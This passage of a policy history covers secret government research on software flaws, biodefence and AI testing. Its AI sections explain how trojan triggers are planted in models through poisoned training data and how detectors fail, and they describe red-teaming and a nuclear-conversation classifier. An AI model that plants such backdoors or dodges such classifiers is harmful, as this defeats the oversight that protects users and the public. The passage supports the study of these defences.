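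If that rate stayed constant, someone else would publish about a quarter of an agency's secret flaws within five years. A Harvard study in the same year, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public reports of flaws in browsers and phone software to estimate that someone else found 15 to 20 per cent of them again within a year. At that rate, more than half would be found again within five years. Method may explain part of the difference, since more researchers hunt for flaws in popular browsers than in the obscure products in a private collection. RAND's figure is also a minimum, because it could not include cases where a foreign agency found the same flaw and kept it secret.

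Supporters of keeping software flaws secret say that disclosing a flaw gives up a source of intelligence, often one that agencies cannot quickly replace, and removes only one of the many flaws in any large program. They also say that Russia and China would not follow if the United States disclosed the flaws it finds. If RAND is right that others rarely find the same flaw, most disclosures would protect people from attacks that would never have happened.

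Supporters of disclosure answer that the agency's own citizens use the same software as its targets and so bear a risk they know nothing about. After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. He wanted governments to report flaws to manufacturers instead of storing them.

EternalBlue shows that an agency deciding whether to disclose a flaw should add the chance of theft to the chance of independent discovery. The NSA may have judged correctly for five years that nobody else was likely to find the flaw, but the attackers did not need to find it because the NSA's exploit had been stolen. The task force's findings suggest that the CIA could not have estimated the chance of theft. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, most computers would have had the fix for years before WannaCry. The NSA would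 have lost five years of intelligence, and only people with access to classified records can judge what that was worth.

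## Secret biodefence research, 1997 to 2011

In the late 1990s American agencies built parts of germ weapons, and planned to make a more dangerous germ, to learn how to defend against an enemy who did the same. Officials call this work threat assessment. It differs from keeping a software flaw secret, because the agencies were creating the danger themselves, not finding one that somebody else had created by mistake. No earlier secret programme is a closer precedent for giving an AI model a dangerous ability in order to study it.

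### Preparing for imagined weapons

The United States had tried threat assessment before, with poor results. Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, traces it to 1942, when a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that germ warfare was feasible and even probable. The committee had little useful intelligence about German or Japanese work. American and British officials assumed that the enemy had already done whatever their own scientists thought possible, and that they had to study attack before they could plan a defence. Germany had no such programme, and Japan's was very different from what they had imagined. The American programme nevertheless continued after the war. In 1949 a second committee mostly recommended better defences, but a year later the military decided to build weapons.

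President Nixon gave up germ weapons in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned them for every country that joined. Neither Nixon's policy nor the treaty specified how far a country could go in studying attacks for defence. *Biological Threat Assessment*, a critical 2004 article by Tucker, cites more specific White House guidelines from December 1975. They allowed studies of American vulnerabilities and the testing of masks, filters and detectors, but did not authorise creating new germs or weapons. For about 20 years the Pentagon described its threat assessments to Congress in unclassified reports.

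Meanwhile the Soviet Union, which had also joined the treaty, employed tens of thousands of people to make germ weapons. Iraq later started a crash programme. Both countries said their work was defensive, and American intelligence did not learn the full extent of the work until officials from these countries defected in the 1990s. These programmes were real, unlike the German one that American officials had imagined in 1942, but the agencies knew little about the weapons.

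### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001, the *New York Times* article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) disclosed three secret projects.

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy small Soviet-designed germ bombs, and its spies looked for one without success. Battelle, a research contractor based in Ohio, then built the agency a model that lacked a fuse and other parts, and tested how it dispersed a harmless substitute. CIA lawyers had approved the work because its purpose was defensive. The White House learned of it only after it had begun, and some of President Clinton's aides doubted that the benefits justified the risks. A White House lawyer led a review by several departments, which found no breach of the treaty, so the tests went on. When they ended in 2000,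 officials argued again over whether the treaty allowed them and could not agree. A State Department official argued that the treaty barred even a partial model of a germ bomb.

In Bacchus, which ran from 1999 to 2000, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available equipment. The factory produced only harmless substitutes for dangerous germs. According to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, the agency wanted to know how easily terrorists could build such a plant, and apparently also whether such a small plant would give off detectable signs. Of the three projects, Bacchus has the least documented legal review. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that all the work had gone through lawyers, other agencies and Congress, but former officials said the Pentagon had not reported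 Bacchus to the White House.

Project Jefferson included a plan to recreate a modified Russian anthrax strain. Just after the Pentagon decided to vaccinate American soldiers against anthrax, Russian scientists published an account of the strain, which resisted Russia's own vaccine in laboratory animals. Russia repeatedly promised a sample but never sent one. The CIA drew up plans to recreate the strain, then hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was turning it into a weapon. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan, under which Battelle would make the strain so that the Pentagon could test the American vaccine against it. When the newspaper described the plan, Pentagon lawyers had approved it and the National Security Council expected to give its final decision that month.

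Each project had a defensible purpose, but nobody was responsible for reviewing them together. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the projects, although he took a strong interest in germ weapons. The CIA's spokesman said the agency had briefed National Security Council staff and the appropriate committees of Congress. Tucker writes that Congress did not hear about the change of policy. Both accounts could be true if a few legislators heard about one project and nobody told them that the agencies had stopped following the 1975 guidelines.

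### What the treaty allows

The first part of Article I of the convention forbids countries from making or keeping germs and toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify the kind and amount. The second part forbids weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

The American government judged its projects under both parts by their purpose. It considered them lawful because they were meant to protect soldiers and civilians. Intelligence officials added that the CIA had built only part of a bomb, and that nobody could have used it as a weapon.

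Critics answered that the second part deliberately makes no exception for protection, because an exception would let a country collect every component of a weapon and call it research. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the government's arms control agency, called the official reading a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation at the treaty negotiations, thought the work "foolish, but not illegal".

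The critics interpret the text better, because the original Soviet bomb was designed for war, no matter who copies it. It is less clear whether an incomplete model counts as a weapon. Their argument also doesn't apply to Jefferson, since making a small amount of a germ to test a vaccine is close to what the first part of the article permits.

Nobody outside the government could settle the matter because the treaty provided for no inspections. That summer, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have required countries to declare certain biodefence sites and open them to inspectors. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason. When reporters asked Clarke, she said the projects and the rejection were "absolutely not" connected.

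### How defence looks from abroad

A vaccine test and preparations for an attack can involve the same germ and equipment. They differ mainly in intent, which foreign governments can't observe, so they tend to react to what a rival is able to do. Tucker calls the result a "biological security dilemma", in which one country's defensive research frightens another into starting its own, some of which may later turn offensive.

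Secrecy makes this worse. The United States left the three projects out of the yearly declarations that treaty members exchange to reassure each other. Some former Clinton officials admitted that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same work. A European official told Brugger that other countries would now find it easier to pass off their own projects as biodefence. Enemark (2006), in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, concludes that such projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the international norm against deliberately causing disease.

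There is little evidence that any government started or expanded a programme in response to the disclosures. Foreign governments said little in public, and a week later the attacks of 11 September drew attention elsewhere. The officials who favoured secrecy had a serious point, because an attacker could learn what to use from a published report on what a vaccine cannot stop. But a government can withhold those details and still disclose that a project exists. In the mid-2000s, experts from outside government audited all of Canada's military biodefence projects every year, and Germany's military programme did no classified research. Both programmes were far smaller than the American one.

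Tucker proposed that the United States declare every project, including the classified ones, withholding only the dangerous details, and that it stop creating germs that no enemy was known to have. He thought Americans were bad at predicting what terrorists would invent, because analysts tend to assume that an adversary will solve a problem the way they would themselves. The 1942 assessment supports this view.

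### The anthrax letters

Two weeks after the newspaper's report, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations, then sent more to two senators in October. The notes inside ended "Allah is great". Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), about 10,000 more people took antibiotics as a precaution, and a large mail centre in Washington stayed closed for over two years.

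The spores belonged to a strain that scientists had first found in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had kept the strain and shared it with other laboratories. The FBI suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the institute, and by August 2002 this was national news. The FBI eventually ruled him out, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him about $5.8 million.

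By 2007 genetic tests had led investigators to a single flask of spores at the institute. Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines, was responsible for the flask. The investigators checked everyone else who could have reached it and concluded that Ivins had acted alone. They cited his late hours in the laboratory before each mailing. They also suggested one possible motive, that his life's work would fail unless something unexpected happened. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The government closed the case in February 2010.

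The FBI had meanwhile asked for an independent review of its science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed that investigators had identified the strain correctly and that nobody had genetically engineered it. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen separately in another batch, a possibility investigators had not explored rigorously. Laboratories had also received imprecise instructions for preparing the samples used in the comparison. Even if the flask was the original source, somebody would have had to grow new spores from it. The committee could not determine how much skill or time the attacker had needed.

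The reviewers did not examine the rest of the evidence and took no position on anyone's guilt. Only at the end of their work did the government tell them about samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Tests of those samples for the strain had given inconsistent results, and the committee said the data, including the classified documents, deserved a more thorough review.

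The Justice Department had claimed that investigators "conclusively" traced the spores to the flask, but the science could not support that much certainty. No jury ever heard the other evidence against Ivins. But nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of this strain, so the spores almost certainly came from a laboratory, and the most likely source is still someone with access to one, even if it was not Ivins.

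### More laboratories and no single overseer

The government responded to the attacks by spending much more on biodefence. It requested about $7.6 billion for civilian programmes in 2005, more than 18 times the level of 2001. By June 2004 over 11,000 people had permission to work with the most closely regulated germs and toxins. The expansion gave many more people the kind of insider access held by the person the FBI would later blame for the letters.

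Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, to look into the expansion. In October 2007 GAO testified that the number of laboratories at the highest safety level had risen from five before the 2001 attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. No agency had the job of tracking the total. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) recommended that the president's national security adviser choose one body to work out how many laboratories the country needed and what combined risk they posed.

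The adviser's staff replied that this was not in the best interests of national security, and did not explain why when the auditors asked. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) found still no overall assessment and no national standard for building or running the laboratories. The number of laboratories registered at the top two safety levels had grown from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010, and the count was incomplete.

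White House science officials denied that the overall risk had increased. GAO relied on elementary probability. If each of n laboratories has the same independent chance p of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GAO gave no value for p. If p were 1 per cent, five laboratories would have about a 5 per cent chance of an accident somewhere in a year, and 15 would have about a 14 per cent chance. Better safety equipment lowers p, so the overall risk could stay level with 15 laboratories if p fell to about a third of its earlier value. The formula leaves out the laboratories' benefits, which an assessment of national need would have had to weigh against the risk.

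Some hazards were mundane. Construction workers near a new top-level laboratory in Atlanta cut an underground cable that protected its electrical system, and the managers discovered the damage only when they investigated a later power failure. No germs escaped. Local building codes had not required anyone to check the cable.

GAO also suggested that health and agriculture officials develop better ways to prevent insiders from misusing germs, because laboratories could not keep complete control of their stocks. The Agriculture Department never told GAO of any effort to develop technology for this purpose. GAO's 2017 testimony *High-Containment Laboratories* warned that some agencies were still overseeing their own laboratories.

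### Compliance review at the biodefence centre

The Department of Homeland Security announced plans for a National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center in 2003 and built it at Fort Detrick. Officials originally intended to classify all the centre's work, according to Okutani, but later planned for a mix of classified and unclassified work. Even so, the government expected more than 95 per cent of the centre's staff of about 120 to need top secret clearances with access to compartmented information, the Congressional Research Service reported in *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007).

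The department set up a compliance office, separate from the research managers, and a Compliance Review Group of senior officials. They check each project against the treaty before it starts and can demand more information. If the group cannot agree, the secretary of homeland security reportedly decides.

This was an improvement on Clear Vision, which the White House reviewed only after it had begun. But everyone in the process worked for the department that wanted the research, and some members of the group also oversaw the research areas. A new national board on dangerous biology had no authority over classified projects. The centre was to have a local safety committee that included members of the public, but the committee's role in judging research was unclear, and much of the work might be closed to its public members.

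Critics wanted several departments to review each project, perhaps under the White House. Tucker, who favoured such reviews, warned that officials could still collude or act in bad faith, especially under extreme secrecy. He cited the Office of Legal Counsel, which had argued that the president could disregard laws against torture. John Yoo's opinions on STELLARWIND came from the same office.

Another conflict of interest was less obvious. Battelle carried out the department's first bioterrorism risk assessment, which was classified and went to the White House in January 2006. Such assessments help the government decide what research it needs, and in December 2006 Battelle won the contract to run the centre that would do some of that research. A contractor in that position gains from finding more threats to study, even if its staff are honest.

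Colonel Gerald Parker, a department official, had said that the centre would not make germs more dangerous merely to see what would happen, but might do so if validated intelligence suggested that somebody else already had. That rule would guard against a repeat of 1942 provided the intelligence was sound, which outsiders could not check.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Insider theft is a danger in both biodefence and AI. An employee can quietly take a germ sample or copy model weights, since the original stays in place. Background checks reduce this risk but cannot remove it. A germ thief needs a laboratory and the skill to grow the sample, while stolen weights can be sent over a network and copied exactly any number of times. However, a well-run computer system can record who copied a file, whereas a freezer does not by itself record who took a sample.

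AI tests also have an ambiguous purpose. A test of hacking ability can help an attacker as well as a defender, so a rival government has reason to suspect it, much as it might have suspected Project Jefferson. Early government tests of AI models for biological and nuclear risk raised a similar problem about how much to publish. No treaty on AI resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, so a lawyer reviewing a classified AI test has no equivalent international rule to apply.

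The objection that researchers create the danger they want to study is weaker for most AI tests than it was for Project Jefferson. A company has usually built the model already, for its own reasons, and the agency only measures it. The objection becomes strong again if testers train a model to be more harmful, or weaken its safeguards and connect it to the internet, as UK AISI did in 2026.

Bacchus was meant to show that a small group could build a germ factory from commercial parts. By contrast, very few organisations can afford to train a frontier AI model, which makes the developers easier to identify and watch. But most of the cost is in the training, which anyone who steals a trained model avoids.

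The government also paid for all three germ projects and could keep each one entirely secret. A company that lends a model to an agency still owns it, knows what it handed over and may be selling the same model to the public. Its employees could notice a problem and speak up, although a company that wants the agency's contracts or goodwill has reasons to stay quiet. The company may know nothing about what the agency does with the results.

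Secret AI programmes have almost the same problem of self-review. The secretary of homeland security made the final decision on whether his own department's biodefence research was lawful. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director similarly both judges and uses dangerous models. Tucker's proposed board, drawn from several departments, would also suit AI tests if its members had access to the compartments that hold the results.

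## The first government tests of AI models for dangerous capabilities, 2019 to 2025

American security agencies used machine learning for years before they began to examine the models themselves. When the NSA assessed SKYNET in 2012, it looked at how often the program picked out the right phones. In 2019 two government research agencies announced programmes to find out whether an enemy could tamper with a model or trick it. By 2024 officials also feared that a commercial model could help someone break into a network or build a weapon, even if nobody had tampered with it.

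### TrojAI and hidden triggers

In February 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, announced TrojAI, a programme on trojans. Trojans, also called backdoors, are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a program that reads road signs might misread a stop sign only when someone has stuck a small red shape on it. An attacker could plant this trojan by adding the shape to some of the training pictures and giving those pictures the wrong label.

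Agencies often buy models, or adapt free ones, without seeing the training data, so the programme concentrated on inspecting finished models, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests and prepared 19,264 models over the course of the programme, about half of them with trojans. Some triggers worked only on one kind of object or in one part of a picture. Others were colour filters over the whole image, which defeated detectors that searched for a small patch.

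In each round NIST published some of the models, with the answers, so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the others sealed. The teams submitted their detectors, and NIST ran them on the sealed models using machines cut off from the internet, so the teams could not inspect those models by hand. NIST posted the scores on a public website. Researchers outside the programme could also download the published models and enter a detector.

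The main score was the probability that a detector would rate a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and when the detector had similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a change to the input that reliably forces a wrong answer. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

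False alarms were a problem throughout. A model whose training images show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this mistake even though nobody planted it. Detectors flagged such "natural trojans" along with deliberate ones. NIST tried to prevent this confusion by training its models well, but did not entirely succeed.

In a round on language models in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1, but the sealed set contained only 12 models and teams could submit more than once. Researchers then tried the four detectors on 12 other models, whose triggers worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. An attacker who can try many times could still use such an unreliable trigger.

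The tests also made detection look easier than it would be in practice, because half the models had trojans. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, 95 per cent of the models it flagged would have trojans. If only one model in 1,000 had a trojan, about 2 per cent of the flagged models would have one. SKYNET had the same problem because couriers were rare among the people it screened.

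Reese and colleagues conclude that the programme met its main aims but that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be sure that it is gone. Attempts at removal also make a model somewhat less accurate, even if it had no trojan. They are much more pessimistic about large language models, for which they call the traditional detection methods obsolete and too resource-intensive to run. The largest model in the tests had about 9 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, so the good scores are little guide to the systems that agencies most want to use. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find.

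According to the report, the threat is real, but hidden triggers are not currently being seen outside the laboratory. This is weak reassurance, because a successful trojan would be hard to notice. Attackers may also have had easier options, such as presenting files of ordinary malicious code as AI models, which researchers have found on model-sharing sites.

### GARD and the NSA's AI Security Center

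DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in the same month as TrojAI. GARD dealt with inputs that trick an unaltered model. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign with visual changes that a person would ignore but that made a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences tended to work against one particular attack, and GARD looked for broader defences.

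GARD's researchers released their test software and data in December 2021. They included some defences already known to fail, so that others could practise finding the faults. The programme's manager, Bruce Draper, told DARPA (2021) that cryptographers had embraced openness and found that technology improves when people are free to try to break it. Academic cryptographers had made the same argument to the NSA in the 1970s. In 2024 DARPA passed new defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

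The NSA publicly entered the field on 28 September 2023, when its director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center. The centre brought together the agency's existing AI security work and was to develop methods for evaluating AI used in national security systems and by defence contractors. Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, quotes Nakasone defining AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". Nakasone was mainly worried about foreign governments stealing American models or corrupting the US government's own. A year later, the centre became responsible for measuring how dangerous commercial models might be.

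### Two civilian institutes

Britain gave the job of testing commercial models to a civilian body with close links to its security agencies. In 2023 the government set up a taskforce with £100 million under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Its advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, and academic researchers. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was not a regulator, and companies let it test their models voluntarily. It published some findings but withheld details of its methods, partly so that developers could not prepare a model for the test.

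In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He said it would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also work more closely with the defence ministry's research laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. The institute kept its researchers on loss of control, so it changed less than the new name suggests. But its work moved closer to that of the intelligence agencies, while it remained outside the ordinary remit of the parliamentary committee that oversees them.

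The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, within NIST, in the same week as the Bletchley summit. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Neither institute could do much about one of the gravest dangers, because the facts its testers needed were secret.

### The nuclear tests

To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which answers are right. A chatbot can produce a confident account of a bomb design that would never work, and a company's staff could not tell. The people who could tell work at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, and at its laboratories. Most of what they know is restricted data. The questions may be secret as well, because a well-chosen question can reveal which step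 a bomb-maker would find difficult.

A model trained on public text might combine facts as Howard Morland did for his article on the hydrogen bomb. If its answer is correct, then under the born-secret rule a private company could be holding nuclear secrets without knowing it, and an official who confirmed the answer would reveal a secret.

In April 2024 Anthropic and the NNSA began a partnership to test Anthropic's model Claude for these dangers. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming it in a secure environment, posing as people trying to get dangerous help. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a search for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings. The two aims are compatible, but the second would make the government a customer for the model it was testing.

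In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones, much as a spam filter sorts mail. They built it without either side handing over its secrets:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate a conversation about weapons development from one about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic.
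2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. The NNSA supplied some example questions, and Anthropic used them to generate artificial test conversations. It did not have to show the government what real users had written.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each label was right. The company made changes and repeated the process.

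The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Anthropic ran the test and the NNSA checked the labels, so no outside party measured these figures. Anthropic also doesn't say in its account whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier.

The three percentages show how small the test for false alarms was. All the errors were missed prompts, so if h is the share of prompts that were concerning,

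0.052 × h = 0.038

and h is about 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If the percentages cover about 300, only some 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting through 80 harmless prompts without a mistake.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on some of its real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were discussing nuclear weapons because of events in the Middle East. A second program, which looks at several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the testers were using deliberately alarming prompts, and the company gave no error rates for real users.

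The published figures measure the classifier and don't show how much information about nuclear weapons Claude held, which was the original question. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, raised a related doubt in *Wired* that October. She argued that if a model had never been trained on sensitive nuclear material, its failure to reveal any would not show that the testers' questions were thorough. Outsiders can't tell from a clean result whether the questions were good or the model lacked the information. The testing was still worth doing, because Morland's article suggests that public material can take a determined person quite far.

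### National Security Memorandum 25

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 24 October 2024. It divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies, according to the danger being tested for and the secrecy of the test.

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
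|---|---|---|
| Hacking | US AI Safety Institute | NSA, through its AI Security Center |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA |
| Chemical and biological weapons | US AI Safety Institute | A pilot project at the Energy Department, with a plan drawn up by several agencies |
| Models acting harmfully on their own | US AI Safety Institute | None assigned in the public text |

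The last row is closest to loss of control. The memorandum has a classified annex, but officials said it covers sensitive matters such as hostile use of AI by other countries. The secret testing described in the public part concerned what people might do with a model.

Testing remained voluntary for the companies. The Energy Department had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of the NNSA receiving a model. It was to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more capable. The department also had to say whether anything should be done to keep restricted data from leaking, which suggests officials had considered that a chatbot might disclose it. Agencies were to share results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed, and the institute would pass warnings to the developer. The required reports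 went to the president through his national security adviser, and the testing provisions did not require any report to Congress.

The plan for chemical and biological tests had to include safeguards so that others would not misconstrue the tests as "offensive capability development", a concern that recalls the quarrel over the germ projects of the 1990s. The instruction did not specify how an outsider could check whether a classified test was developing an offensive capability.

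The memorandum left the list of banned uses to a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). This bound the agencies' own use of AI and did not restrict companies. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

- track or target people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or unlawfully suppress free speech
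- discriminate unlawfully, or infer someone's religion, race or politics from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- remove human control over actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The framework also banned intelligence reports based solely on AI unless they carried sufficient warnings (Breaking Defense, 2024). Agencies could still use AI to classify someone as a suspected terrorist, the kind of task the NSA had tried SKYNET for, but only with safeguards such as testing and monitoring. The memorandum required agencies to set up a procedure for waiving the safeguards on such "high-impact" uses. An official inside a secret programme could therefore waive them, and the people affected would probably never know.

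The deadlines for setting up the tests ranged from 120 to 270 days, so they all fell after President Trump took office in January 2025. His administration later replaced the memorandum.

### TRAINS and the change to CAISI

On 20 November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce that it chaired. The first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says the members would jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. The taskforce gave a small civilian office access to specialists with secret knowledge, and it gave the security agencies a regular part in work that the public knew mainly through that office.

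In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as an end to using national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with companies and the unclassified tests for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, and it was also to assess foreign models. Under Memorandum 25, the institute had been asked to consider risks to civil rights and free expression where appropriate, but Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI did not include them. TRAINS continued, and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The British and American governments both kept the work that mattered most to the security agencies.

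### What secrecy adds to a test and what it costs

A public test of a dangerous ability usually measures a substitute for it. For instance, testers may ask about published biology and assume that a model that answers well would also help someone make a weapon. A classified test can measure the dangerous ability directly. If intelligence shows that a particular group has the material for a weapon but doesn't know how to process it, testers can check whether the model supplies the missing step. Secret questions also stay out of the training data, so a model cannot do well just by having seen the answers.

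When a government tests a commercial model in secret, nobody outside can check whether the testers marked an answer wrongly or gave up too soon. TrojAI's researchers, by contrast, found out how fragile the detectors were because they could rerun them on different models and compare the results. A low score on a secret test might mean that the model is harmless or that the testers didn't know how to draw out its full abilities. If the government used a high score to restrict the model, the company would be in much the same position as the editors of *The Progressive*, who could not read the evidence against them.

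A second team with clearances could repeat the work, and TRAINS brought together enough agencies to make this possible. Repeating the work would catch scoring errors, but would be less likely to catch an assumption that all the experts share, such as the belief before Castle Bravo that lithium-7 was inert.

Some of the secrecy is also avoidable. NIST kept its test models sealed but let anyone see the rules and download examples. The same approach would suit many tests of hacking ability, since a simulated company network can be realistic without revealing anything about a real one. It would work less well for nuclear weapons, because a question about an invented bomb design cannot test whether a model knows how to build a real one.

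## Proposals for a state-run project to build advanced AI, since 2024

Since 2024 some writers, legislators and officials have wanted the American government to lead the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. This would go further than testing commercial models, which companies still own and whose development they still direct. By December 2026 the government had announced no such project, although it had gained considerable influence over the companies.

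### Manhattan Projects for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made the idea famous in June 2024 with a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI companies and cloud providers to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily in a joint venture with the government, rather than be seized by it. The government would deal with them much as the Defense Department deals with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would reserve military uses for itself and leave civilian uses for the companies to pursue later.

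Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast, and admitted he was not confident that a government project would be competent. His plan for overseeing it takes up one footnote, where he advises against repeating the Manhattan Project's secrecy towards Congress and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. He does not say who would inspect their work afterwards. He also had a financial interest in how people saw AI's future, because he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024).

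That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a 12-member body that advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defence would give their supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

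Under this plan, private companies would apparently do the work and the government would pay them to work faster. The recommendation does not provide for safety tests or outside inspection. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, so the vote does not show how strongly each commissioner felt about this one. Critics said the evidence that China was racing to AGI was weak.

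The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons (2026) recalls in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. His department now runs the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered that November to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research. The government owns the laboratories, and companies contribute models and computing power. The mission is a science programme, and the order does not make AGI its goal. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, puts the companies' commitments at $2.4 billion worth of computing and urges the president to use it to cure cancer.

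The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of American national income at their peak. The same share today would be about $100 billion a year. The commitments to Genesis come to about a fortieth of that.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures the computing used to train models, estimated in 2025 that a project that pooled the country's AI chips and spent at a comparable rate might train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, and the chips would need more than seven gigawatts of electricity. Epoch did not predict that Congress would spend the money. The New Atlantis puts the investment already committed each year to Stargate,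 a private data centre project, at roughly that of the Manhattan Project at its peak, so companies may reach this scale without the state.

### Control without ownership

*Soft Nationalization*, published by the research group Convergence Analysis in August 2024, argued instead that the government would gain control of AI companies in steps and take them over completely only as a last resort. The industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers. Companies such as Google had also built their plans around AI, so the government could not easily buy only their AI laboratories.

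The essay lists 13 groups of measures, each ranging from mild to severe. Officials supervising a company might first ask it for data, then station someone permanently on its premises, then appoint directors or even executives. They might limit what it builds by first requiring reports on large training runs, then requiring licences, and in an extreme case banning the work. One of the essay's writers later stressed that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wanted only some kinds of control.

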